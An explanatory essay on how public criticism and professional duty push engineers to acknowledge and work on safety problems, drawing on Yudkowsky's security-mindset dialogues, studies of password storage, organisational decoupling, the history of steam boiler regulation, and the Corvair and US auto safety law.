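# Pressure on engineers to acknowledge safety problems: public criticism, professional duty and safety practice from steam boilers to AI

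## Admitting a safety problem and working on it

Engineers who build dangerous things, such as boilers, cars, reactors or software that moves money, have to decide how much effort to spend on what could go wrong. Sometimes they look for dangers without being asked. At other times a newspaper, a regulator, an injured customer or a worried colleague has to raise the problem first, and keep raising it. Such disputes go back at least to the steam boiler and its safety valve. Since about 2014, critics have also pressed AI researchers to admit that their systems might come to pursue aims nobody intended.

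This kind of pressure can lead someone to acknowledge a safety problem, which means saying that it exists, whether or not anyone acts on it. It can also lead to safety work, which is technical effort to find how a system can fail and to make it fail less often or less badly. An engineer can quietly redesign a weak valve without acknowledging a problem, and a chief executive can tell a reporter about losing sleep over safety without doing any safety work. Critics easily confuse the two because they can hear an acknowledgement but usually cannot see the work.

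Engineers use several practices to work on safety problems, and Leveson (2020) describes their use in industries such as commercial aviation and nuclear power in *Safety III*. In hazard analysis, engineers examine a design before anything has broken and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In testing to failure, they load a component, or attack a program, until it breaks, so that the designers learn its limits. Near-miss reporting collects events that almost became accidents. In independent review, the design is checked by people who do not answer to the manager whose schedule depends on it. The authority to stop lets a named person halt a launch or a production line without first having to win an argument.

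In *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), a column on near misses, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman observes that safety professionals tend to see a near miss as a warning, while nearly everyone else sees it as a sign that the risk was low.

### Mr. Topaz and his drones

Some of the vocabulary for this subject comes from two fictional dialogues published in November 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In both, Amber, who has money and good intentions, talks with Coral, who works in computer security.

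In the first, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral explains why ordinary testing misses so much. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has one chance in 10^2,300 of doing so, and testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may go straight to one of them instead of trying inputs at random. Years without a failure are therefore very weak evidence that the program can withstand a deliberate attack.

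Coral calls the first skill needed here "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Such a programmer worries that a thief will read the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key. But the computer can still reconstruct the passwords, and a thief might trick it into doing so. Someone with what Coral calls "security mindset" dislikes having to assume that nobody will ever read the file. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file still lacks what he needs to log in, so the argument that the system is safe no longer depends on the assumption the first programmer was defending.

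The people Coral calls happy innocents rank below both. They picture how their system will work and don't ask how it might fail until somebody prompts them.

Mr. Topaz, in the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is one of these. His company has raised a hundred million dollars to build merchant drones, which will fly around countries with weak markets, buying and selling goods at prices a machine-learning system calculates. Amber has invested in it. People at the company feel that security can wait until there is a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber suggests that somebody might fool the drones into handing over money, Topaz replies that of course nobody is going to program them to give money to just anyone.

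Topaz can acknowledge a safety problem, though. After the press started to speculate about rogue drones merging into giant robots with laser eyes, he told his investors he was "very concerned" about the ethics of drone safety and had discussed it at length over lunch. Amber has already said that people at the company's lunches complain about regulation. Topaz was also responding to the danger the journalists imagined, and he did not address the one Amber had raised.

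Amber next suggests that the investors press Topaz to appoint a Special Advisor on Robustness, who would report to the chief technology officer. Coral thinks this would be useless even with a good advisor, because an outsider brought in by the investors would have little political capital and would need to win an argument every time she wanted a risky service switched off by default. For a comparable project, a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security people working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Hiring is also a problem, because people without security skill can't easily tell who has it. They are apt to choose somebody who looks sober and boasts that his system rejects nine thousand common passwords.

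Amber asks Coral to talk to Topaz gently, without dwelling on what he is doing wrong, bringing up strange edge cases, or opening with anything demanding, such as a new programming language or a review board for code changes. Coral answers that she could certainly find a message he would like. It would sound related to drone security and require little of him, but it "of course does not actually cause his drones to end up secure". The adviser would then enjoy having Topaz on her side and mistake that for having fixed the drones.

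The warning has force because Coral thinks security adds a lot of development time. Her optimistic lower bound for a project this new is two extra years or 50% more time, whichever is less. A message that doesn't call for a delay has already lost most of its content. One reader remarked that the whole dialogue still applies if the drone company is replaced with a laboratory building artificial general intelligence, and Yudkowsky plainly meant it to.

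### A million to one

Amber then argues for a more modest goal, saying that even raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would surely be worth a great deal. Coral objects that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds of failure against success at 1,000,000:1 and supposes that a few tactful tips improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1. That would raise the probability of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, or four more secure products in a million such companies. To get Topaz to 10%, advice would have to multiply his odds of success by about 111,000.

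If the chance of success is p and advice multiplies the odds by k, the new chance is kp / (1 − p + kp). For a project that starts at 15%, the same fivefold improvement raises the chance to about 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points from tips that did nothing for Topaz. The graph of this relationship is the logistic curve of the title, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and Coral advises spending effort on projects in the steep part.

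The arithmetic is right, but it rests on several assumptions. It treats the drones as either secure or not, so halving the money a fleet loses to thieves counts as no improvement. It assumes that advice multiplies the odds by the same factor no matter who hears it. The result depends almost entirely on the first number, although Coral has never met Topaz and concedes that Amber may have misdescribed him. Another reader asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once.

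Coral can include that question in her calculation. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that she has misjudged the man and his project belongs at 15%. The fivefold improvement then adds about 0.3 percentage points on average, some 800 times her figure, almost all of it from the case in which she is wrong. That is still a small gain, and she might do better to spend the week on someone else. But the curve only shows what follows if Topaz is hopeless, which is not evidence that he is.

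### Whether prompting can work

Coral bases this on her claim that anyone who doesn't show ordinary paranoia "spontaneously on their own cognizance without external prompting" cannot do security at all. If she is right, outside pressure can get such engineers to admit a safety problem, but it can't make them able to fix it.

Experiments with programmers support part of this. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong* (2017), researchers gave participants a programming task that involved storing users' passwords, and told only some of them to do it securely. None of the others did. One thought the study was about something else, and another hadn't noticed that a password needed protecting. One participant who was told to store the passwords securely still used MD5, an old and weak hash function, and insisted he would have stored them securely even if he hadn't been told.

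This study was small, with twenty computer science students according to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021). The students said they would have taken more care over a commercial product, but later experiments weaken that excuse and suggest that developers are rarely cautious without prompting. Freelance developers also ignored password security unless prompted, and even developers who believed they were coding for a company seldom stored passwords securely on their own initiative.

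Prompting may still be useful. The task in these experiments was password hashing, Coral's own main example of deep thinking. Perhaps only an unusual mind could have invented it, but a student can now look it up if someone tells him he needs to. Coral partly admits this when she says that a smart ordinary paranoid can get by on a simple system by copying standard practice. She would reply that merchant drones are new and have no standard practice to copy. That seems fair, but it narrows her claim a lot. The claim is strong when defences have to be invented for something unfamiliar, but weak when others have already worked them out.

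Some companies learned late. One reader of the Topaz dialogue watched a large maker of medical equipment become what the reader called "OK at security". The company decided that security had become more important and gave the job to an in-house developer who had moved into management. It paid for consultants, training and trips to hacker conferences. After some years the new security chief could judge the consultants' work and hire real experts, which Coral thinks a company like Topaz's can't do. The reader doesn't say what changed the company's mind, so outside pressure may not have been the cause.

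The same reader saw a second big company begin to follow the same course, and its security people quit because they were tired of having no influence inside the company. John_Maxwell, a commenter on the first dialogue, described a firm that hired expensive consultants after a major data breach and some bad press. The firm never set up a security team, and it skipped one of the most basic steps that would have prevented the same vulnerability from recurring.

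These anecdotes come from people writing under screen names and can't be used to calculate a success rate. All three firms came to security late, and their results seem to have differed because of what management kept paying for and tolerating. Inborn talent isn't an obvious factor. John_Maxwell doubted the talent theory because exam marks in his computer security class formed a single peak, while a gift that people either have or lack should produce two. A defender of Yudkowsky conceded that Yudkowsky had offered little evidence that the skill is untrainable. Coral herself acknowledges in the first dialogue that talent benefits greatly from practice.

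Another objection is that Topaz may not be making a mistake. A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy pointed out that banks and similar companies lose some money to fraud every year, but the loss is a tiny part of their costs, so they buy moderate protection and ignore the security experts who want much more. Losses a hundred times larger would ruin them, but they think that unlikely. Coral partly agrees. She says that if a product stays off the Internet, holds no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone, its makers probably do best to fix bugs as they turn up.

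The drones carry money, so they fail her test. Another reader noted that Topaz could get rich by reaching the market first and selling the company before the thefts begin. In that case his neglect makes sense for him but harms his customers, and teaching him won't fix it, because ignorance isn't the cause. John_Maxwell quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier's proposal to make software companies legally liable for flaws in their software.

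### Rules from outside and offices for show

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, would call liability an extrinsic measure. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives that outsiders impose on designers, generally on the premise that the designers would not choose the safe design by themselves. Such measures therefore usually require some way to catch and punish designers who ignore them. Intrinsic measures are meant to make designers want the safe design. Baum's examples include building norms among colleagues, using messengers whom the designers respect, framing the message appealingly, and stigmatizing harmful work.

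Most proposals for AI are extrinsic. Baum thinks the intrinsic side matters at least as much, partly because people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, since burning one would become a way to protest the ban. Engineers could react similarly to an imposed safety rule, by treating safety as their critics' cause. Topaz already shows some of this reaction. The newspaper stories put him off so much that Amber had trouble convincing him she wasn't another alarmist. The evidence for Baum's argument is thin. He takes his cases from outside AI because there was little research on AI to use, and the flag example rests on a common belief about what a ban would do rather than on observed effects.

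Despite the apparent conflict, Baum's advice on framing is compatible with Coral's warning as long as the framing changes only how the request sounds. "Your best engineers will admire you for this" may be a better way to ask for a six-month delay than "you are being reckless". Coral's objection applies if the request no longer includes the six-month delay.

Rules can backfire even when nobody resents them. Dekker (2024) cites Barry Turner, who in 1978 traced disasters to the administrative arrangements meant to prevent them. Turner found that these procedures can help a risk grow unrecognised through normal organisational life.

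The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) had already explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* how an organisation can adopt a safety procedure in full and change nothing. Organisations face pressure from laws, professions and public opinion to have certain departments and policies. Having them brings legitimacy, and therefore money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the organisation's output. Because they often interfere with daily work, the stable solution is to keep the formal structure separate from that work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if everyone ignores it. Accountants assign a value to a safety department whether or not it makes a measurable contribution.

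Decoupled organisations keep inspection to a minimum and make what remains ceremonial, because real inspection would expose the gap. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments tend to help them by accepting credentials at face value, since checking is more trouble. Topaz's Special Advisor would fit this pattern, because her title and office would allow investors to stop asking questions.

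Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. They argue that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and often work hard behind the scenes to get things right. They decline to judge whether decoupling leaves society better or worse off. Their paper is theoretical and suggests ways to test its claims.

Later research on safety staff fits the theory rather well. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" in a wider sense, for everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, and argue that it is primarily a performance. Since nobody can easily measure whether people are safer, evidence of activity replaces evidence of safety. They divide safety work into four kinds, which a hostile blog post, *smoke screen safety*, summarises as affirming that safety is valued, proving it to outsiders, setting and following rules, and changing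 the physical work environment. Only the last alters the thing that might hurt someone. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three and had trouble getting physical changes made. Many could not say what a given task was for, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

### Telling work from words

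An outsider rarely gets to sit in on a design review, so he has to go by what shows.

Money and staff are the easiest signs of safety work to check. Safety work takes people's time, so a company that can't name anyone who spends the week on it is probably not doing any. Actual spending is better evidence than a promise to spend, a difference that came to matter with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research. But an organization can spend heavily on safety and still be complacent. Rae and Alexander (2017) point out in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA put great effort into identifying and managing safety problems but was still very reluctant to believe that it had any.

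The power to delay a release is harder to fake. Provan and colleagues studied safety professionals, and line managers' aims still came before their advice. It is useful to find out whether anyone responsible for safety has ever delayed a product, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody has used a veto, perhaps no release has yet warranted it, but after several rushed releases it is more likely that the power isn't real.

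It also matters whether a test could have come out badly. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for any safety activity that makes people more confident than its power to reveal real problems warrants. They apply the term to particular occasions rather than techniques, so the same method of hazard analysis can be good at revealing problems when one team uses it and useless when another does. Topaz tests his drones to make sure that they don't crash or give out too much money, but nobody tries to rob them, so the results will keep being good. For any test, one can ask which result would have changed the plan and whether anybody wrote that down beforehand.

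Several readers of the dialogue wanted to settle the dispute with Topaz by offering cash to anyone who could break the drones, and one suggested ten million dollars per flaw. This is a good idea, but companies that run such schemes are known to refuse payment when the person in charge doesn't consider the flaw serious. The test can only go against Topaz if someone other than Topaz decides which flaws are serious.

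The remaining sign is who found the problem. When a company's own engineers keep finding dangers before its critics do, they are showing the unprompted caution that Coral looks for. When every repair follows a headline, the company is relying on reporters to find its faults, and the repairs will probably stop when the reporters move on. A single case proves little, because a firm that is just starting to learn will hear about its first faults from outsiders. Over the years, its own people should catch a growing share. That share is hard to see from outside, since the public may never hear of a fault that engineers find and quietly fix, and a careful company that keeps silent can look the same as one that never checked.

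## Steam boilers, 1800 to 1915

James Watt's steam engines, the most advanced of the late 1700s, used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Much of their force came from condensing the steam, which left a partial vacuum for the piston to move into. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and soon Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States were building engines that used steam at much higher pressure to push the piston directly. These engines were more powerful and cheaper to run. Watt thought they would kill people, and he campaigned against them.

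Most of the danger in a steam engine came from the boiler. The cylinder holds a little steam for a moment, but the boiler holds a large amount of water far above its ordinary boiling point, kept liquid only by pressure. If a seam tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) compares the energy in a typical Mississippi steamboat boiler to about 300 pounds of dynamite. Boilers had also improved more slowly than engines. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler inspection company, describes early boilers made of copper or cast iron, with lead or even wooden tops, in whatever shape was easiest to make.

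In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich, with fatal results. *The Times* said that Watt's engines would not explode in this way. Trevithick complained that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had done their utmost in newspapers and private letters to make the accident sound "very different to what it really is". Nancy Leveson quotes his letter in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

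Trevithick had reason to be suspicious of Boulton and Watt, who sold the low-pressure alternative, had just lost their patent, and stood to gain if customers feared high pressure. Their warning could still have been right, and Leveson thinks Watt's prediction was correct. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, are less sure, because low-pressure boilers on American steamboats had injured more people than high-pressure ones up to 1832. However, that is a count of injuries rather than a rate, and most of the later deaths occurred on the western rivers, where high pressure was standard.

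### Valves and plugs

The campaign and the accidents slowed the spread of high-pressure steam in England. According to Leveson, public pressure also forced the makers to add safety devices.

One device was the safety valve, a weighted lid over an opening in the boiler. When the steam pressure is high enough to lift the lid, steam escapes. The other was the fusible plug. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, describes how Trevithick drilled a hole in the boiler below the normal water level and filled it with lead. If the water fell too low, the exposed lead would melt and steam would escape through the hole. He also fitted a locked safety valve that a workman could not easily tamper with.

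Explosions kept increasing, partly because safety valves and fusible plugs dealt with only some of the ways a boiler can fail. Marten collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and assigned a cause to 649 of them. He attributed 137 to excess pressure, often because someone had wedged or overweighted the safety valve, and 114 mainly to low water. Even perfect valves and plugs would therefore have prevented at most about two fifths of the explosions he could explain. Most of the others came from corrosion, bad construction or weak internal tubes. A valve set for a new boiler gives little protection once rust has thinned the plates, because the boiler can then burst at its ordinary working pressure. Marten warned that many of the recorded causes were probably wrong, but the errors would have to be very large for valves and plugs to have been capable of preventing most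 of the explosions he classified.

Operators also had reasons to defeat the safety valves. Some were foolish, as when an American captain, overtaken by another boat, jumped on the valve and swore he would beat her or blow up. But Bernhardt points out that a steamboat without reserve power could lose control in a swift current and hit the shore, and that more passengers had drowned in such accidents than had died in boiler explosions. An engineer who held the valve down might think he was protecting the boat. Other operators had little choice. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, cites a steamboat mechanic who had carried out manoeuvres he knew to be dangerous because the captain ordered them, and who wanted the right to refuse.

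Designers assumed that operators would be careful and competent. When a boiler exploded, people usually blamed the operators or the owner. Leveson notes that hardly anyone criticised the engineer who had designed it.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The figures came largely from a steamboat captain's private list, and Denault's later recount found 2,221 deaths over roughly the same period. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* gives 185 explosions on the western rivers over three decades and 45 in the rest of the country.

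Nobody could say with confidence why boilers exploded. Some engineers believed that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which detonated. Others blamed electricity. A popular theory was that cold water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour and burst it.

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed dozens of people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he gave money for apparatus to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians generally count this as the first federal research grant. Over six years, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water did not decompose into explosive gas in a boiler, and that a boiler could explode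 without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further, the reverse of what the flash theory predicted.

These results were slow to reach the people who ran boilers. Langlois and colleagues report that the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the study, and that few practitioners on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the study. Even so, Marten reported that an English jury in 1866 still blamed exploding gas for an accident that he traced to a weakness around the boiler's manhole.

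Leveson wrote her essay because she saw software in a similar state. Programmers were inventing tools faster than anyone was testing whether they worked, and engineers were trusting programs to control dangerous machines. She praised a Canadian utility for keeping its reactor shutdown program to about 6,000 simple lines, with hardware backups. The comparable system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and mixed the shutdown functions with ordinary control. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software, and restored them only after a series of massive overdoses.

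She did not want engineers to copy Watt and oppose the new technology. Her model was Elihu Thomson, who answered fears about high-voltage electricity in the 1880s by developing safety devices and arguing that they would help a company compete. This is sensible advice for a technology that people will build anyway. But boilers also had added safety devices, such as safety valves and fusible plugs, and for decades these did not bring the explosions under control.

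### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress considered bills on steamboat boilers in 1824 and 1832 but passed neither. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation.

The Act required an inspection of the boilers every six months, but it set no test and did not define what counted as a failure. The inspector's only income from the work was the five dollars paid by the owner who applied for the inspection. Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but the Act set no way to establish their skill. It relied more on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a civil suit the explosion itself was evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could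 show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the next law, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Newspapers accused members of the U.S. Congress of criminal neglect. This time Congress gave inspectors specific instructions. Once a year they had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, with quarter-inch plates, had a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch and so was tested at 165. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test splits without exploding.

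The pressure test doesn't depend on knowing every cause of explosions, because a boiler too weak for its job should fail the test, whatever has weakened it. A boiler that holds at 165 pounds per square inch will also hold at 110 the same day. Software has no real equivalent to this test, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next.

The 1852 Act required steamboats to have a water supply that worked while they were stopped, because most explosions happened at or near docks, where the engine and the pump it drove stopped but the fire kept burning. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and anyone who weighted a valve risked eighteen months in prison. Engineers needed a licence and had to report defects to the inspectors. They would lose the licence if they did not.

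Enforcement was patchy at first. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853) complained that most boats in the New York district were still unready and that the inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners. A second article under the same title noted that the law exempted ferries, tugs and all steamers under 150 tons. On the western rivers, where boats commonly ran at steam pressures of 175 to 200 pounds, inspectors were content if they could hold the pressure to 170.

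Explosions fell sharply anyway. Langlois and colleagues compared explosions and deaths with the distance people travelled on western steamboats each year, using an updated version of estimates that other researchers had made in the 1970s. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 29 |
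| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

Explosions per mile had been getting rarer since the 1820s, so the first drop is not by itself evidence that the 1838 law worked. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, the age of the boats and crowding, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. From 1853 to 1860, explosions occurred at a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of this reduction to the pressure test. Better pumps, water gauges and boiler iron were spreading in the same years, so the law was probably not the only cause. Leveson writes that the law "corrected the problems" with steamboat boilers but leaves out the long improvement before it.

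One part of the 1852 programme failed. The law required fusible metal on boilers, and the Treasury promoted a patented device, the Evans safety guard, to meet this requirement. By 1855 the guard was on hundreds of boats, but it apparently worked badly. Steamboat engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resented losing control of their own machinery. According to Bernhardt, their revolt had ended the guard's use by the early 1860s. Baum worried about this kind of reaction to imposed rules, though engineers might have accepted a guard that worked.

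### French rules and British insurers

As early as 1817, after several explosions, a British parliamentary committee recommended that steamboat boilers be made of wrought iron, inspected, pressure-tested and fitted with two safety valves. Parliament rejected the resulting bill. Owners objected to inspectors entering private property. They also argued that rules would soon be out of date and that no sane manufacturer wanted his own boiler to explode. A new standard would have been hard to apply to the thousands of boilers already in use.

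France had only about two hundred steam engines in the early 1820s, and no boiler had yet exploded there. Parisians were nevertheless alarmed by the news from abroad and by the factories next door. In 1823 the interior minister moved to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. Its commission, which included Laplace and Ampère, proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two plates that would melt at a set temperature. In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the boiler wall:

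t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick. The required thickness grows with the diameter, which gave engineers a reason to put the water in narrow tubes. Fressoz thinks this helped produce the water-tube boiler, a safer design that the French engineer Julien Belleville later sold to navies. The rules did not keep high-pressure engines out of France. French manufacturers took them up sooner than British ones, mainly because French coal was expensive.

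Even thick boiler walls corrode, but the government mining engineer who visited each French boiler once a year looked only at the outside, mostly to check that it had the required devices. A French manual of 1830 complained that complying with the rules gave owners legal protection, although most accidents came from poor maintenance. After an explosion, the mining engineers tended to blame the workers, because a badly worn boiler would have called their own inspections into question.

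British manufacturers acted on boiler safety when they thought the government might intervene. In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester industrialists founded an association to inspect its members' boilers. Fairbairn warned that they had to solve the problem themselves or risk state intervention. He refused to offer insurance because he feared it would make owners careless. The association never attracted many members. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to found a company that did sell insurance, and by 1865 that company covered more than 10,000 boilers. It charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and 3 for insurance. The insurers typically made five inspections a year, including one inside the boiler, where they tracked corrosion and proposed repairs.

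In the 1860s France and Britain each had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, but the rate for British boilers inspected by insurers was about two. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. The total number of explosions in Britain still fell in the 1870s as inspection spread, even though industry was using more steam. Leveson attributes the British improvement to high standards "finally enforced" late in the century. Fressoz shows that Britain had no regulations for industrial boilers until 1902 and insurers did most of the enforcing.

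### The American boiler code

The 1852 Act did not cover factories or locomotives. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. Leveson attributes the gap to British standards, but some of it has other causes. The United States had about twice Britain's population. One explosion, at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, or 15% of the American total if that total includes everyone who died in the fire that followed. Many American boilers were also in remote sawmills, where the machinery was poor and hardly anyone checked it.

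Rates per boiler are a fairer comparison. For 1882 to 1892, Fressoz gives 20 explosions and 29 deaths per 10,000 boilers in the United States, against 4.9 explosions and 2.4 deaths in the United Kingdom. American boilers were about four times as likely to explode, and each explosion killed about three times as many people. Weak inspection probably explains a good part of the difference in explosion rates, but it is less obvious why it would make each explosion deadlier.

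The United States had a company on the British model, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, but too few owners bought its policies to bring the national rate down. Inspections could also miss defects. The Brockton boiler had passed an inspection about three months before it went through the factory roof, and the official inquiry blamed a hidden defect.

A second Massachusetts shoe factory exploded in December 1906. Jim Thomson's *Learning from Ignorance* (2013) describes how a five-man board then wrote the state's boiler rules, which became the strictest in the country. In 1911, while American engineering societies were adopting their first codes of ethics, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee to write rules that other states could use. ASME issued its boiler code in 1914 and published it in 1915. The code specified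 details such as the distance between rows of rivets and the capacity of relief valves, and most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law. By about 1970, American boiler explosions had almost disappeared, although steam pressures had risen enormously. By then manufacturers also had better steel, reliable welding and ways of finding cracks that no inspector could have seen in 1905.

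## Cars, trains and the engineer's duty to the public, 1965 to 1980

ASME's boiler code set technical rules, but the codes of ethics that American engineering societies adopted in the same years dealt mostly with business etiquette. In September 1914 the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) approved a code of six articles, none of which mentioned the public. The code required members to act as faithful agents of their clients. It barred them from damaging another engineer's reputation, taking over a job he was about to get, undercutting his fees, reviewing his work without his knowledge, or praising themselves in advertisements.

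ASCE had considered a much stronger rule in 1877. Hoke, the society's general counsel, recounted in a 2007 column that its secretary, Gabriel Leverich, proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to stay on a job after their employers overruled them "in matters involving serious risk to property and life". The board rejected the resolution. Its members thought no respectable engineer would put business ahead of the public's welfare, so they considered a written rule unnecessary and possibly insulting.

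Some early codes mentioned the public. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code in 1912 that dealt with disclosing possible dangers to people. But an engineer who disclosed a danger could still lose his job for it, and neither society offered him help.

### Nader and the Corvair

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that car makers knowingly sold dangerous designs and blamed drivers for the deaths, much as people had once blamed boiler explosions on whoever tended the fire.

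His first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small General Motors car with its engine at the back. The 1960 to 1963 models had swing-axle rear suspension. Each rear wheel sat on a half-axle with a joint only at its inner end, so the wheel tilted whenever the half-axle swung up or down. In a hard turn, the road pushes sideways on the tyres, especially the outer ones, which carry most of the weight. With a swing axle, this push tends to lift the back of the car, and as the body rises, the bottom of the outer wheel tucks in underneath it. The tyre then runs on its edge and loses grip, and the tail swings out. In the worst case, the wheel rim digs into the road and the car rolls over.

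The Corvair's rear engine made this more likely by putting about 60% of the weight over the back wheels. To counter this, General Motors relied on owners to keep the front tyres much softer than the rear, at about 15 pounds per square inch against 26, so that the front would lose grip first. A garage attendant who pumped all four to the same pressure removed the protection without knowing it.

Nader quoted a patent application from the 1950s in which Maurice Olley, an engineer at General Motors, had warned that a plain swing axle could lift the rear of a car and roll it over. The company also left off the early cars a front stabilising bar that would have helped. It made the bar standard for 1964 and added a spring at the rear. For 1965 it replaced the swing axle with a design that had joints at both ends of each half-axle and kept the wheels nearly upright.

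The book therefore came out a year after General Motors had fixed the design. The company's engineers had done safety work on the new cars while the company went on denying in court that the old ones were defective. The redesign did not help the more than a million people who had bought the old cars.

The Corvair may not have been unusually bad. In 1972 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded from road tests that the 1963 model handled at least as well as some other cars of its time. Nader rejected this conclusion. Two of the cars in the comparison, the Volkswagen Beetle and the Renault Dauphine, also had swing axles, so the tests could show that the Corvair was no worse than its rivals but not that the swing axle was safe.

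Nader also wanted to know why car engineers had kept quiet. In Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, written half a century later, he recalls "cruel suppression of technical dissent" in the industry over both safety and exhaust fumes. He says the censorship extended to the Society of Automotive Engineers, which the industry controlled. He also points out that a Caltech professor, Arie Jan Haagen-Smit, and not General Motors' own engineers and chemists, proved in the 1950s that cars were causing California's smog. Nader is a campaigner describing his opponents, but in the smog case an outsider did make a discovery that the industry was well placed to make.

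General Motors then unintentionally helped Nader by hiring private detectives to look into his personal life. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, publicly apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee. That September President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which both houses had passed without a vote against it.

The Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars met the standards and notify owners of any safety defects they found. The first standards, most of which took effect in 1968, required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver. The law was less able to make companies look for defects or admit them, and General Motors later took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that some of its engineers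 knew was faulty.

### Lives saved and Peltzman's objection

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Prevented deaths can't be counted directly, so the agency calculates them from the deaths that occurred. Kahane (2015) explains the method in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. He starts with the people who died each year and the equipment in their vehicles, then applies NHTSA's estimates of how well each device works. If a device cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45% and 55 people died despite having it, about 100 would have died without it, so the device saved about 45.

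Kahane added up such results for nearly every safety device and got a total of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. The yearly number rose from 115 to 27,621. His total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any rule required it, or without a rule, so the law doesn't account for all of them.

Driving also became safer for other reasons, probably better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% per mile travelled over the same period. Kahane's figures imply that the death rate in 2012 would still have been more than 50% below that of 1960 if the devices had saved nobody that year.

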